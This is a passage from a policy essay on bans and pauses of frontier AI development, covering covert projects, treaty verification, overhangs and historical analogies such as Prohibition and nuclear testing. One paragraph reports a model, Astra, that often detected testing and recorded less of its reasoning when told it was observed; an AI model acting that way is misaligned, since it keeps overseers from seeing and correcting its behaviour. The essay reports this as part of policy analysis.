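Acting early is not always dangerous. The power stations that switched to cleaner coal before 1995 cut pollution before the law required it. Buying chips early does not make a company test its models less, although it may let the company build a dangerous system sooner. The danger is greatest when a company skips safety work to meet the deadline, or when people do something they cannot undo, such as draining a wetland or publishing a model that anyone can copy.

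An exemption for existing models encourages the dangerous kind of rushing, because a model qualifies if it is released before the ban, however little it has been tested. The exemption can also keep old systems in use for too long. Di Maria and colleagues give the example of American power stations in the 1970s, when strict emission standards applied only to new ones. Owners kept their old boilers running longer, and pollution fell more slowly than the government had hoped.

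The AI Act could have a similar effect on high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or policing. In the version reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 111*, the rules cover private companies' systems already on the market before August 2026 only if their design later changes significantly. A company might therefore put off a redesign, even one that would make its system safer. The EU changed the Act's timetable in 2026, but a later cut-off date doesn't remove this incentive.

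Lawmakers could instead exempt only models that have passed a specified set of tests, regardless of release date. The company in the example would then gain nothing by stopping its tests in month 12, although it might run them faster. Or lawmakers could allow no exemptions, which would remove the reward for an early release but make the ban more expensive for companies and customers. Even then, a company that hopes to evade or outlast the ban may want to run its most useful experiments before the deadline, because its researchers will remember how they built a model even if the company has to withdraw it.

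Shorter notice also helps, as when the US government cut Nvidia's notice from 30 days to about a week. Congress cannot give short notice of a ban that it has debated in public for a year, but it could limit the exemption to models released before the bill was introduced, so that companies could not qualify by rushing out a model during the debate.

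## Secret development under a ban

Once a ban is in force, developers no longer have a deadline to beat, and those that want to continue must either defy the law openly or hide their work. A company or country engages in covert development when it continues forbidden work in secret while claiming to comply. Critics of bans worry about this more than about open defiance, which governments can see and respond to.

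### Pretending to comply

In 2023 the programmer and open-source advocate Eric Raymond attacked the six-month halt that the Future of Life Institute had proposed. In *Against an AI Research Moratorium*, posted on the forum LessWrong, he writes that every company and government can stop, refuse publicly, or "stealth-defect", which means announcing a stop and carrying on. He argues that those who really stop lose power to those who pretend. He therefore predicts a covert arms race, which the most secretive and paranoid groups would probably win without the public knowing what they were doing.

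Raymond doubts that a moratorium would slow AI development much, because many of these groups can fund large research budgets from past success. He does not say that it would bring AI sooner. His main complaint is that the wrong people would develop it first.

Some readers replied that a moratorium delays AI even if one laboratory cheats. If the three leading laboratories stop and the fourth continues in secret, the delay equals the fourth laboratory's lag behind the leaders plus the time it loses to secrecy. If it is a year behind and secrecy slows it by six months, the delay is 18 months. This reply assumes that the leaders comply. If the leading laboratory is the one that cheats, the delay is only the six months lost to secrecy.

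Other readers doubted that a laboratory could keep such a secret. It must hire people who can do the work and will stay quiet, but it cannot ask whether they will stay quiet without giving the secret away. The list of contributors to GPT-4 ran to about three pages. If each employee independently has a one in a thousand annual chance of talking, the chance that someone talks within a year is 5 percent with 50 employees and 39 percent with 500. One reader offered Volkswagen as a possible counterexample, because it sold diesel cars for years with software that reduced their emissions only during official tests.

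Readers also pointed out that AI chips come from very few factories, so governments could follow them from there to the data centres.

Raymond proposes that everyone publish their code and training data, and that governments treat concealment as a crime. Somebody would still have to check for concealment, so developers would still have a reason to hide their work. A reader defended the proposal by noting that a secret developer under a ban works while everyone else has stopped, whereas under Raymond's rule it would compete alone against developers who help each other. But the secret developer could also read everything the others publish and add its own discoveries. Li Gan's model also supports immediate publication, but only if nobody withholds anything.

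### When cheating pays

Let R be the value of the prize, s the chance that a secret project succeeds if nobody stops it, and C its cost. Let d be the chance that inspectors catch the project before it finishes, and F the penalty if they do. If a company that complies gets nothing from the technology, cheating pays when

(1 − d)·s·R > d·F + C.

Suppose that before a ban five equally matched companies compete for a prize of 100, and each spends 10. Each expects 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. After the ban, four companies obey and the fifth continues in secret. It has no rivals but also fewer chips and staff, so say s is 0.5. If F is 50 and C is still 10, the company expects

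(1 − d) × 50 − 50d − 10 = 40 − 100d.

This is more than the 10 the company expected before the ban only if d is below 30 percent. In that range, the critics are right that the ban has made development more attractive to a company that defies it. If d is between 30 and 40 percent, the company still cheats, but it has less to gain than before the ban. If d is above 40 percent, the company is better off stopping.

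The result depends heavily on the example's assumptions.

| | Cheating pays if d is below | Cheating pays better than the open race did if d is below |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40% | 30% |
| Hiding doubles the cost to 20 | 30% | 20% |
| The penalty is 150 | 20% | 15% |
| Two companies cheat, each with s = 0.25 | 20% | 7% |
| Hiding cuts s to 0.2 | 14% | Never |

The critics' argument is strongest when exactly one company secretly breaks the ban. But if one company can work out that cheating is profitable, so can the others, and each additional cheater makes cheating less profitable.

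The example also supports the critics' point about carelessness, because the risk of discovery grows with time. If inspectors have a 2 percent chance of finding the project in any month, adding six months of safety testing to a 12-month project raises the chance of being caught from 22 percent to 30 percent. This would cut the company's expected gain by about half, from 18.5 to 9.5, even with no rival in the field. The company could shorten the project by using more chips, but a larger site is easier to find.

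If the prize is very large, with R at 10,000, cheating is worthwhile until d reaches about 99 percent. No realistic inspections would deter the company, but they could still stop it. With d at 90 percent, the company would try, but its chance of finishing would be only half of 10 percent, or 5 percent. If twenty companies tried independently with the same odds, however, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64 percent.

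A developer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone has nothing to gain from building it, but one of Raymond's readers argued that most developers doubt the danger and that it takes only one to continue the work. If so, a ban that relies on fear of the technology would leave development to those who fear it least, who are also the least likely to take precautions.

Another LessWrong post goes further than Raymond and claims that no moratorium could work, because companies would always race towards the "forbidden fruit". A reader objected that, by the same reasoning, nobody could prevent any act that brings a reward if it succeeds and a loss if it fails, yet people refrain from such acts all the time. The reader also pointed out that the post had left out the penalty for getting caught. The writer added it, but assumed that only failed projects would be punished, because a company that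 succeeded would be beyond the reach of the law.

That assumption is plausible for superintelligence, and the condition above already includes it, since a company that finishes never pays F. In the example, cheating still stops being profitable at 40 percent. The post shows that a company will break the law if the reward is large enough compared with the risk, but this is equally true of tax fraud. Its better point is that police can be content to reduce the number of burglaries, whereas a single success would defeat a ban on AGI. Inspectors would therefore have to do well against every secret project, which is demanding but does not make cheating profitable.

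### Profits and output under prohibition

Critics of bans often say that prohibition enriches whoever stays in the business. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, worked out when this is true of illegal drugs. In their model, a seller pays c to produce a unit and A to hide from the police. The police catch a share p of the sellers, confiscate the drugs and impose a penalty F. Sellers compete until their average profit is zero, so the price is

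(c + A + pF)/(1 − p).

Suppose a unit costs 100 to produce (c), sellers spend 20 per unit on hiding (A), the chance of being caught is 20 percent (p), and the penalty is 100 per unit (F). The price is then 175. A seller who escapes makes 55 on each unit, and one who is caught loses 220. If the penalty doubles and sellers spend no more on hiding, the price rises to 200 and those who escape make 80. The harsher penalty enriches sellers who escape, but sellers as a group are no better off.

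The result depends on free entry, because newcomers keep the average profit at zero. Few organisations can build frontier AI, so a single developer that broke the ban might keep the whole gain. But a company in hiding cannot advertise, so it would struggle to profit as a drug seller does, by charging customers more. The model fits the smuggling of AI chips better, because smugglers sell a standard product to many buyers and are easy to replace.

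Prohibition can also increase spending on a product while reducing consumption of it. Becker and colleagues cite estimates that a 10 percent rise in the price of drugs reduces consumption by about 5 percent. Total spending then rises by about 5 percent, and all of it goes to people who produce, smuggle and hide drugs. Growth in a black market's revenue is therefore poor evidence that a ban has increased supply.

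Becker and colleagues partly agree with Raymond about who stays in a banned industry. When the United States prohibited alcohol in 1920, most legal producers left the industry, and companies that were better at evading or bribing the police replaced them. Becker and colleagues presume that these companies would have had higher costs in a legal market, since otherwise they would already have dominated it. If AI developers are similar, a ban would leave the work to less skilled developers who are better at hiding it.

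Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated how much Americans drank from figures on deaths, mental illness and crime, because nobody recorded illegal drinking. Consumption first fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose over several years to between 60 and 70 percent. It hardly changed immediately after Prohibition ended in 1933.

Miron's later studies found smaller effects. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, concluded that national Prohibition reduced deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease often caused by drinking, by about 10 to 20 percent. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, had found only a modest effect on drinking and did not rule out an increase. One explanation he considers is a forbidden fruit effect, in which people wanted alcohol more because it was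 illegal. The data gave some support to another explanation, that illegal suppliers could evade the law so cheaply that prices did not rise much.

These estimates differ on the size of the effect, but they give little reason to think that Prohibition produced more alcohol than a free market would have. This is only mildly reassuring for a ban on superintelligence, because stopping 70 percent of projects would still be a failure, even though a 70 percent fall in drinking is a large success. The rebound is also worrying because it suggests that illegal suppliers improve with practice.

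### Two secret weapons programmes

A government can use its police and army to keep a project secret, and may have little reason to fear a penalty. The Soviet biological weapons programme is one example. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and forbids member countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. Over the following years, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made medicines and vaccines.

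In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980, but Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

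The convention provided for no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Both d and F were therefore low, and the Soviet Union secretly violated the ban, as Raymond predicts. The case also weakens the reply that employees would reveal a secret programme. Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet programme, yet it stayed largely hidden for well over a decade. In a police state, the chance that a given worker would talk in a given year must have been far below one in a thousand.

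It is less clear that the convention caused the expansion. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons in secret since the 1920s, and in the early 1970s its scientists were urging the leadership to exploit new genetic engineering methods. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe the United States had given up its own weapons, although it had done so under a decision President Nixon made in 1969. Like the Americans who raced against a German bomb, they were competing with a programme that did not exist, and inspections might have shown them this.

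Iraq is a better case of outside pressure creating a secret programme. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. As a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concludes from Iraqi sources that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. According to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, a commentary on her article, Iraq's nuclear effort had been drifting before the attack, and the reactor was poorly designed for making weapons.

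The attack also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, but Braut-Hegghammer judges that ten years later Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb. International inspectors had largely missed the programme. Allison and Herzog (2025) recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that inspectors discovered its extent only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War.

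The strike gave Iraq a stronger motive to build nuclear weapons but reduced its means of doing so, and by Braut-Hegghammer's account the motive mattered more. Historians still dispute this, because nobody knows what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. A bombing is a much greater provocation than a treaty, and Iraq had been bound by the treaty for years without starting a weapons programme. The case is therefore better evidence about enforcing a ban by force than about adopting one. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that such attacks can drive a programme into secrecy and give the attacker a false sense of security.

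### How large a secret AI project could be

A large data centre is harder to disguise than a biological weapons laboratory, which can pass for a vaccine factory. The most detailed plan for enforcing a ban on superintelligence relies on this difficulty. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that supports such a ban, published the plan as a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the most dangerous AI development everywhere.

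The proposed treaty would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the level in the House version of Sanders and Casar's bill. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a facility that inspectors can visit.

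The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how long a secret cluster would need for a forbidden run, and how hard the cluster would be to find. The power figures are based on 700 watts per chip and exclude cooling.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Can others find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Yes, it is hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 1.2 days | Probably |
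| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | Increasingly difficult |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Difficult |

A cluster of 1,000 chips might escape notice and could finish a forbidden run in less than two weeks. But the limit is deliberately low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in 2025, took about three times as many operations as the limit. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 1,000 chips more than three years and 10,000 chips about four months. With current methods, a secret project that wanted to overtake the frontier would need a site so large that intelligence services could probably find it. If that makes d higher than 40 percent, the company in the earlier example would not try.

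Inspectors could search for secret data centres in several ways. Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, so inspectors could trace many of them through sales records. Satellites can detect a large site's electrical substations and waste heat. Scher and colleagues also suggest visiting every aluminium smelter, because smelters use enough power to hide a data centre's consumption.

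Chips already smuggled are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s had probably reached China illegally by 2025. One percent of the lower figure would be enough for a 1,000-chip cluster. The treaty would therefore give owners reasons to come forward. They could keep their chips and run existing AI models on them under supervision, and governments might pay for chips or subsidise the electricity. Becker and colleagues show that a taxed but legal trade can drive out illegal sellers if the penalties for evading the tax are high enough, which supports this approach.

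Better algorithms would gradually make secret projects harder to find. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, 370 chips could do the work of today's 10,000 after three years, and 41 could do it after five. Intelligence services would then probably miss a project that they can probably find now.

For this reason the treaty would also ban research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and track where they work. Large research teams would probably attract attention, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers using ordinary computers to work on a different approach to AI might not. Detection is therefore weakest against secret research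 that would make later projects easier to hide.

Allison and Herzog describe a similar contest over nuclear weapons. Technology that helps people hide a weapons programme improves steadily because companies develop it for other purposes, while detection improves in jumps after failures. After Iraq's programme was discovered, for example, international inspectors gained broader powers in countries that accept those powers. Allison and Herzog think detection still has the advantage in the nuclear field. Inspectors enforcing a ban on superintelligence could not wait for a failure to show them where their inspections were weak.

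### Inspecting a government that hides its own project

A government that wants the treaty to work can search its own territory with police powers, tax records and informers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that compliance is much harder to verify when a government sabotages the search, perhaps by hiding undeclared chips on a military base. For such cases they rely partly on foreign intelligence and partly on whistleblowers, whom other countries would offer asylum. If the Soviet case is a guide, a whistleblower could take more than a decade to appear.

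Coalition members could also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the coalition's decision, and would face at most 20 such visits a year. But the coalition's Executive Council would have to agree unanimously to each inspection, and the council's only members at first would be the United States and China. Under the draft, either country could veto an inspection of its own sites, much as the Soviet Union could block action against itself in the Security Council. Each could still watch the other with its own spies and satellites, and a veto would arouse suspicion.

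Slow or uncertain detection also affects countries that want to comply, because in game models rivals stop only if they trust each other or soon learn who has stopped. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They concede that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

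If the coalition found a secret project, it could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, force. The precedent of Osirak is discouraging. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which everyone knew about, Iraq worked on a nuclear programme that inspectors largely missed. The precedent is particularly discouraging because the treaty would gather AI chips in known places, partly so that others could disable them.

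Allison and Herzog note that a state hiding a nuclear programme may also speed it up if it fears discovery. A secret AI project could speed up very quickly, since its government might seize the country's legal data centres and use their chips. Scher and colleagues considered requiring countries to dismantle all AI chips and the means of making them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because the world would also lose the safe uses of AI that depend on those chips.

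## Faster progress after a pause ends

Even a ban that nobody evades can end if it expires, a new government repeals it, or a country withdraws from the treaty behind it. Some critics think a ban would do the most harm when it ends, because developers could then use all at once the chips and ideas that had accumulated unused. Researchers call this stock of unused inputs an overhang.

### What builds up during a pause

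Suppose a law forbids companies to train more capable models but changes nothing else. Chip designers keep improving their chips, and companies keep building data centres, which can run existing models for customers until the pause ends. Researchers test new training methods on small models. Investors who expect the pause to be short may keep their money ready. Large training runs stop, so researchers can't learn things that require a large run, such as how a more capable model misbehaves.

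A stricter pause lets fewer advances in hardware and algorithms accumulate before it ends. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would restrict chips and research into training methods as well as training itself. Holden Karnofsky, in *We're Not Ready*, would like the whole world to stop work on more capable AI, but he is less sure about a partial pause. He thinks that if governments banned large training runs but not work on algorithms and hardware, much faster progress and a fiercer race could follow when the pause ended.

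### Belrose's argument

In her 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose made the fullest case that a pause causes sudden jumps. Safety researchers, she writes, find a fault in a model, try a correction and see whether it helps. A pause would confine them to models no more capable than GPT-4, which she thought was already fairly well aligned. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study, and in her view their theoretical work from those years achieved little.

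Researchers still have work to do on today's models. Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests on its new model, Astra. About half the time, Astra could tell that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when the testers told it that someone was reading. The testers could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Researchers could work on problems like these for much longer than a few weeks without needing a more capable model.

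Belrose next assumes that chips will keep improving. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, and at that rate chips would offer 16 times as much computing power per dollar after a ten-year pause. But a pause might slow this improvement, because AI companies are among the biggest buyers of such chips. If they bought fewer, chip designers would have less money and less reason to improve them.

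Once the pause ended, companies could use the better chips immediately, and Belrose expects that AI would then become much more capable very quickly. A commenter on her essay replied that progress might return to its old trend only gradually, and only partly.

Belrose believes that almost all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in capability. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can use well-tested systems to check the new one and can correct their mistakes. After a big jump, they may get only one attempt. Many supporters of a pause agree with her. She quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who thinks AI is so dangerous largely because people must get it right on the first critical try.

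Governments could soften the jump by lifting the pause gradually, but Belrose doubts they would. Countries outside the pause would be catching up, and politicians would face growing pressure to end it quickly. She concludes that the overhang would add more risk than the extra safety research would remove.

### How much time a year's pause buys

The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* lets us compare the two effects. In it, companies working at full speed need 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists. Their computing power doubles every six months, but the pace of research rises only with the square root of computing power, so that pace doubles every 12 months.

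If companies work at full speed until month T, the research they complete is proportional to 2^(T/12) − 1. They finish in month 18, so the whole task takes 2^1.5 − 1, or about 1.83, units of research.

Now suppose they put only half as much of their computing power into capability research. Their capacity falls by a factor of √2, and they finish when

2^(T/12) − 1 = √2 × 1.83.

This gives T = 22.1 months. Halving the effort adds only four months, because the companies do more of the work later, when they have more chips.

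The same equations show what happens if the companies pause for the first 12 months while their chips accumulate. Their research capacity has doubled by the time they start, so they finish when

2^(T/12) − 2 = 1.83,

which gives T = 23.2 months. The pause delays the end by only 5.2 months, and the work after it takes 11.2 months instead of 18. If computing power also stops growing during the pause, the companies resume exactly where they left off and finish in month 30.

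Longer pauses shorten the work further. After a two-year pause with chips accumulating, the work would take six and a half months. But the companies never finish before month 18, however long the pause. In this model, an overhang speeds up progress after a pause but cannot bring the technology sooner than if there had been no pause.

Faster progress still leaves less time for safety research. In the model, safety research continues during a pause, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

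| | Finishing month | Months of work after the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 18 | – | 75% |
| 12-month pause, computing power doubles every six months | 23.2 | 11.2 | 52% |
| 12-month pause, computing power grows at Belrose's rate for chips | 28.5 | 16.5 | 43% |
| 12-month pause, computing power stops growing | 30 | 18 | 40% |

Gan fitted his model to the 75 and 40 percent figures, and the other figures for pauses follow arithmetically from his equations. The third row shows that better chips alone would create only a small overhang. Most of the overhang in the second row comes from companies buying many more chips during the pause.

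All these figures assume that safety researchers learn as fast during a pause as at any other time, which Belrose denies. If they learned nothing while chips accumulated at the full rate, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 to 87 percent, because the period after the pause would be shorter and leave them less time to learn. The pause reduces the danger only if they learn at more than about 37 percent of their usual rate. If they learned nothing but computing power stopped growing too, the chance would rise only to 76 percent. People who are unsure how useful a pause would be therefore have a reason to limit chips as well.

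Even 37 percent may be too low a threshold. The model assigns a fixed danger to each step in capability, so faster progress adds danger only by leaving less time for safety research. If sudden jumps are also dangerous because governments and companies cannot react in time, the pause has to produce more research to be worthwhile.

Some people would rather wait to pause until AI is closer to being dangerous. In the same model, if the companies paused for a year halfway through the gain in capability, at about month 15, the remaining work would take one and a half months instead of three, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 65 percent. Half of the danger in the model comes from having capable systems in use, and by then those systems would be quite dangerous even while nobody was training new ones. *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues for pausing early because nobody can stop development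 at the precise moment when it becomes necessary, and because one successful pause would make another more likely.

### Whether investors and researchers would wait

A LessWrong post of November 2026 opposes a pause for a different reason from Belrose's. It predicts that a pause would drain investment from AI and slow progress long afterwards. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (Heninger, 2023), a study for AI Impacts, describes how this could happen. New technologies depend on promises of future success, and a ban makes those promises less believable, even if it is supposed to be temporary. Venture capital moves elsewhere quickly and might also return quickly. Researchers are slower to leave, but if students choose other careers for several years, the field cannot easily make up the loss.

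A pause is unlikely to cause both a large overhang and a large loss of investment. If investors leave, companies buy fewer chips, so developers have fewer to use afterwards. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether people know when the pause will end. A company that knows it can resume in 12 months has good reason to keep its staff and fill its data centres, but keeping idle staff and chips is risky if nobody knows the end date.

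The pause may also last longer than planned. Heninger argues that when a temporary ban is due to expire, the coalition that won it will usually still exist, while the industry that opposes it will be poorer and less influential. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett points to the bans on human cloning and on editing the genes of future generations, which governments may never lift. An indefinite pause causes no burst of progress, but it also denies people the technology's benefits, which is Barnett's concern.

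When bans end, other rules often replace them. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with strict guidelines. The pause did not drive investors away for long, since Genentech, one of the first companies to sell products of the technique, opened in 1976.

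### The search for past overhangs

Heninger looked for evidence that technologies progress unusually fast after a pause. He examined several hundred graphs, mostly from a database of costs and production and from 21 case studies of technical progress. He looked for cases where a steady trend stopped for an outside reason, such as a war or a law, while an important input kept improving, and where a burst of growth then returned the technology to its old trend.

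The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Apart from a new record in 1947, little happened until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once private buyers could get them, jet-powered cars raised the record rapidly for two years, but it did not quite reach its old trend before stalling again.

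Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators also slowed and then sped up, but for technical reasons. Each slow period ended when engineers found a better design. The government completely reversed Prohibition, yet Americans drank less after it than before. Heninger could not find comparable data on production costs, which would have been a better test.

He concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace after a pause. In his closest case, builders of record-breaking cars bought almost none of the world's jet engines, so engines improved just as fast without them. AI might differ because AI companies buy so many chips that a pause would slow chip improvement too.

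Heninger's study includes several hundred graphs, but very few of the technologies were banned and then freed, which makes it weaker evidence on this question. One reader of the study suggested, as a possible example, the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which limited battleships until 1936. The United States then built warships very quickly during the Second World War. Heninger found signs of such a burst in the American figures, but not in the figures for most other great powers, and he decided that the data were too unreliable to use. The war would have led the Americans to build many ships with or without the treaties.

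Another reader pointed to AI itself, where researchers have often beaten the previous best results soon after better hardware let them run methods that had needed too much computing power. This shows that AI developers can quickly use new chips, but not how many unused chips they would have after a pause.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The pause in nuclear testing looks more like what Belrose fears. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The United States and Britain initially promised to stop for one year. In December 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, but it did not, and the pause held until the Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would test again.

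| Year | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |

The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests in the last four months of 1961. One of them, on 30 October, was the largest human-made explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union together carried out 175 tests, more than in any other year.

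It is unclear whether the pause reduced testing overall. From 1959 to 1962 the two countries averaged 61 tests a year, more than the 48 they carried out in 1957 but far fewer than the 111 in 1958, when they were hurrying to finish before the moratorium. The rush before the pause and the burst after it cancelled much of the pause's effect on the number of tests.

Part of the burst was a true overhang, because weapons designers kept working during the moratorium and had new designs ready to test. But politics also increased the number of tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing during the crisis over Berlin, less than three weeks after East Germany began to build the Wall, and each side's tests put pressure on the other to respond. The burst did not last long. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned all tests except underground ones.

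The Soviet Union could test so much more than the United States in 1961 because it had prepared in secret before announcing its decision to resume. President Kennedy complained in March 1962 that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for experiments that might never take place. An AI company might have the same trouble keeping researchers during an open-ended pause, while a government with a secret project could order its researchers to stay. If a pause will probably end suddenly, the competitor that prepares for the end gains a lead, so its rivals have to prepare too.

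### Ending restraint in steps

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says he would rather have developers seek approval for each new level of capability, and he thinks it is a mistake to imagine a single pause followed by a sudden return to racing. He works at Anthropic but was writing for himself. A company would show an independent body why its next step was safe, take that step, and then have to make its case again. Accumulated advances would then not all be released at once, and researchers would regularly get slightly more capable systems to study, as Belrose wants.

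Developers would keep finding better methods during a pause. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years if the leader stood still, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. Progress on algorithms would probably slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again. Carlsmith doubts countries could maintain a worldwide halt for decades but thinks a few years is feasible. The rules could compensate for better algorithms by lowering the limit on computing power over time.

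Carlsmith also proposes a way to decide when to end a pause. During a delay, people keep dying of causes that a safe superintelligence might prevent, and humanity remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He puts an individual's yearly risk of death at about 0.75 percent, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1 percent. On these estimates, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives future generations. He expects the first few years of a pause to meet this condition easily. He criticises campaigners who would keep a ban until scientists almost all agree that AI is safe, because they ignore the harm from each further year of delay.

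Within one country, a regulator could give these approvals without building AI, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft. Approval is much harder between rival countries. To judge whether an American system was safe, international inspectors might have to see how it worked, and the United States would assume that anything they learned could reach China. If China also had a secret project, each approval could help that project catch up, which would shorten the time both countries could safely wait.

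## Work moving to rivals who are not bound

A regulator can approve or refuse the next step only for developers under its authority. When one company or country holds back, rivals that keep working may catch up. Researchers and investors may move to wherever the work is still allowed. If the developers who hold back are the careful ones, they leave the work to careless ones. Each of these effects can happen without the others, though critics of one-sided restraint often treat them as one. A rival that catches up may be as careful as the developer that stopped, and a researcher who changes employer may bring good habits to the new one.

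### The race to make insulin

The DNA moratorium that the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues proposed in July 1974 covered only certain experiments, such as those that would give bacteria new toxins. Nobody could enforce it, but there is no well-known case of a scientist breaking it in the seven months before the Asilomar conference. Few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew each other, and they had to wait only a short time, so they had little to gain by breaking it.

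The next restriction came in June 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, issued guidelines that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. University researchers had to follow them to keep their grants, but private companies did not have to.

Three teams were soon competing to make human insulin in bacteria, so that diabetics would no longer depend on insulin from pigs and cattle. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene in early 1977 using a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. At Harvard, Walter Gilbert's team had to wait while the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments for seven months. In September 1978 the team travelled to a British military laboratory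 that was secure enough for work with human genes, but because of contamination they cloned rat insulin instead.

That same month the private company Genentech announced that it had made human insulin. Its researchers and their partners at the City of Hope medical centre had built the gene from chemicals. The strictest guidelines covered genes taken from human cells, so Genentech avoided much of the trouble that Gilbert had by using a synthetic one.

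The guidelines therefore probably helped Genentech, which was not bound by them, to win. But Genentech said it followed them voluntarily, and its method was arguably safer because the researchers knew the full sequence of the DNA they put into the bacteria. The choice of method also mattered at least as much to the win as the company's legal freedom. Nothing suggests that the guidelines made insulin arrive sooner, since they slowed two of the three teams and gave the third no new reason to hurry.

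### Stem cells after 2001

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. The cut-off was the day he announced it, so nobody could rush to create lines that would qualify. Scientists could still create new lines with money from companies, charities or individual states, and the limit did not apply to other governments.

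Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting later papers that cited the field's early discoveries. They compared how American and foreign output changed after 2001, using similar research as a benchmark. American scientists produced 35 to 40 percent less embryonic stem cell research than the comparison predicted. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Output then recovered, mainly because of researchers at elite universities and those who worked with foreign partners.

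This is good evidence that a one-sided limit can make a country lose part of its lead, and that the loss can be temporary. Researchers at elite universities could more easily find private donors, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research. Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell scientist, moved from San Francisco to Cambridge in England in 2001, but a scientist with a foreign partner did not need to emigrate. The study does not show whether progress slowed worldwide, because it compares American research with research elsewhere.

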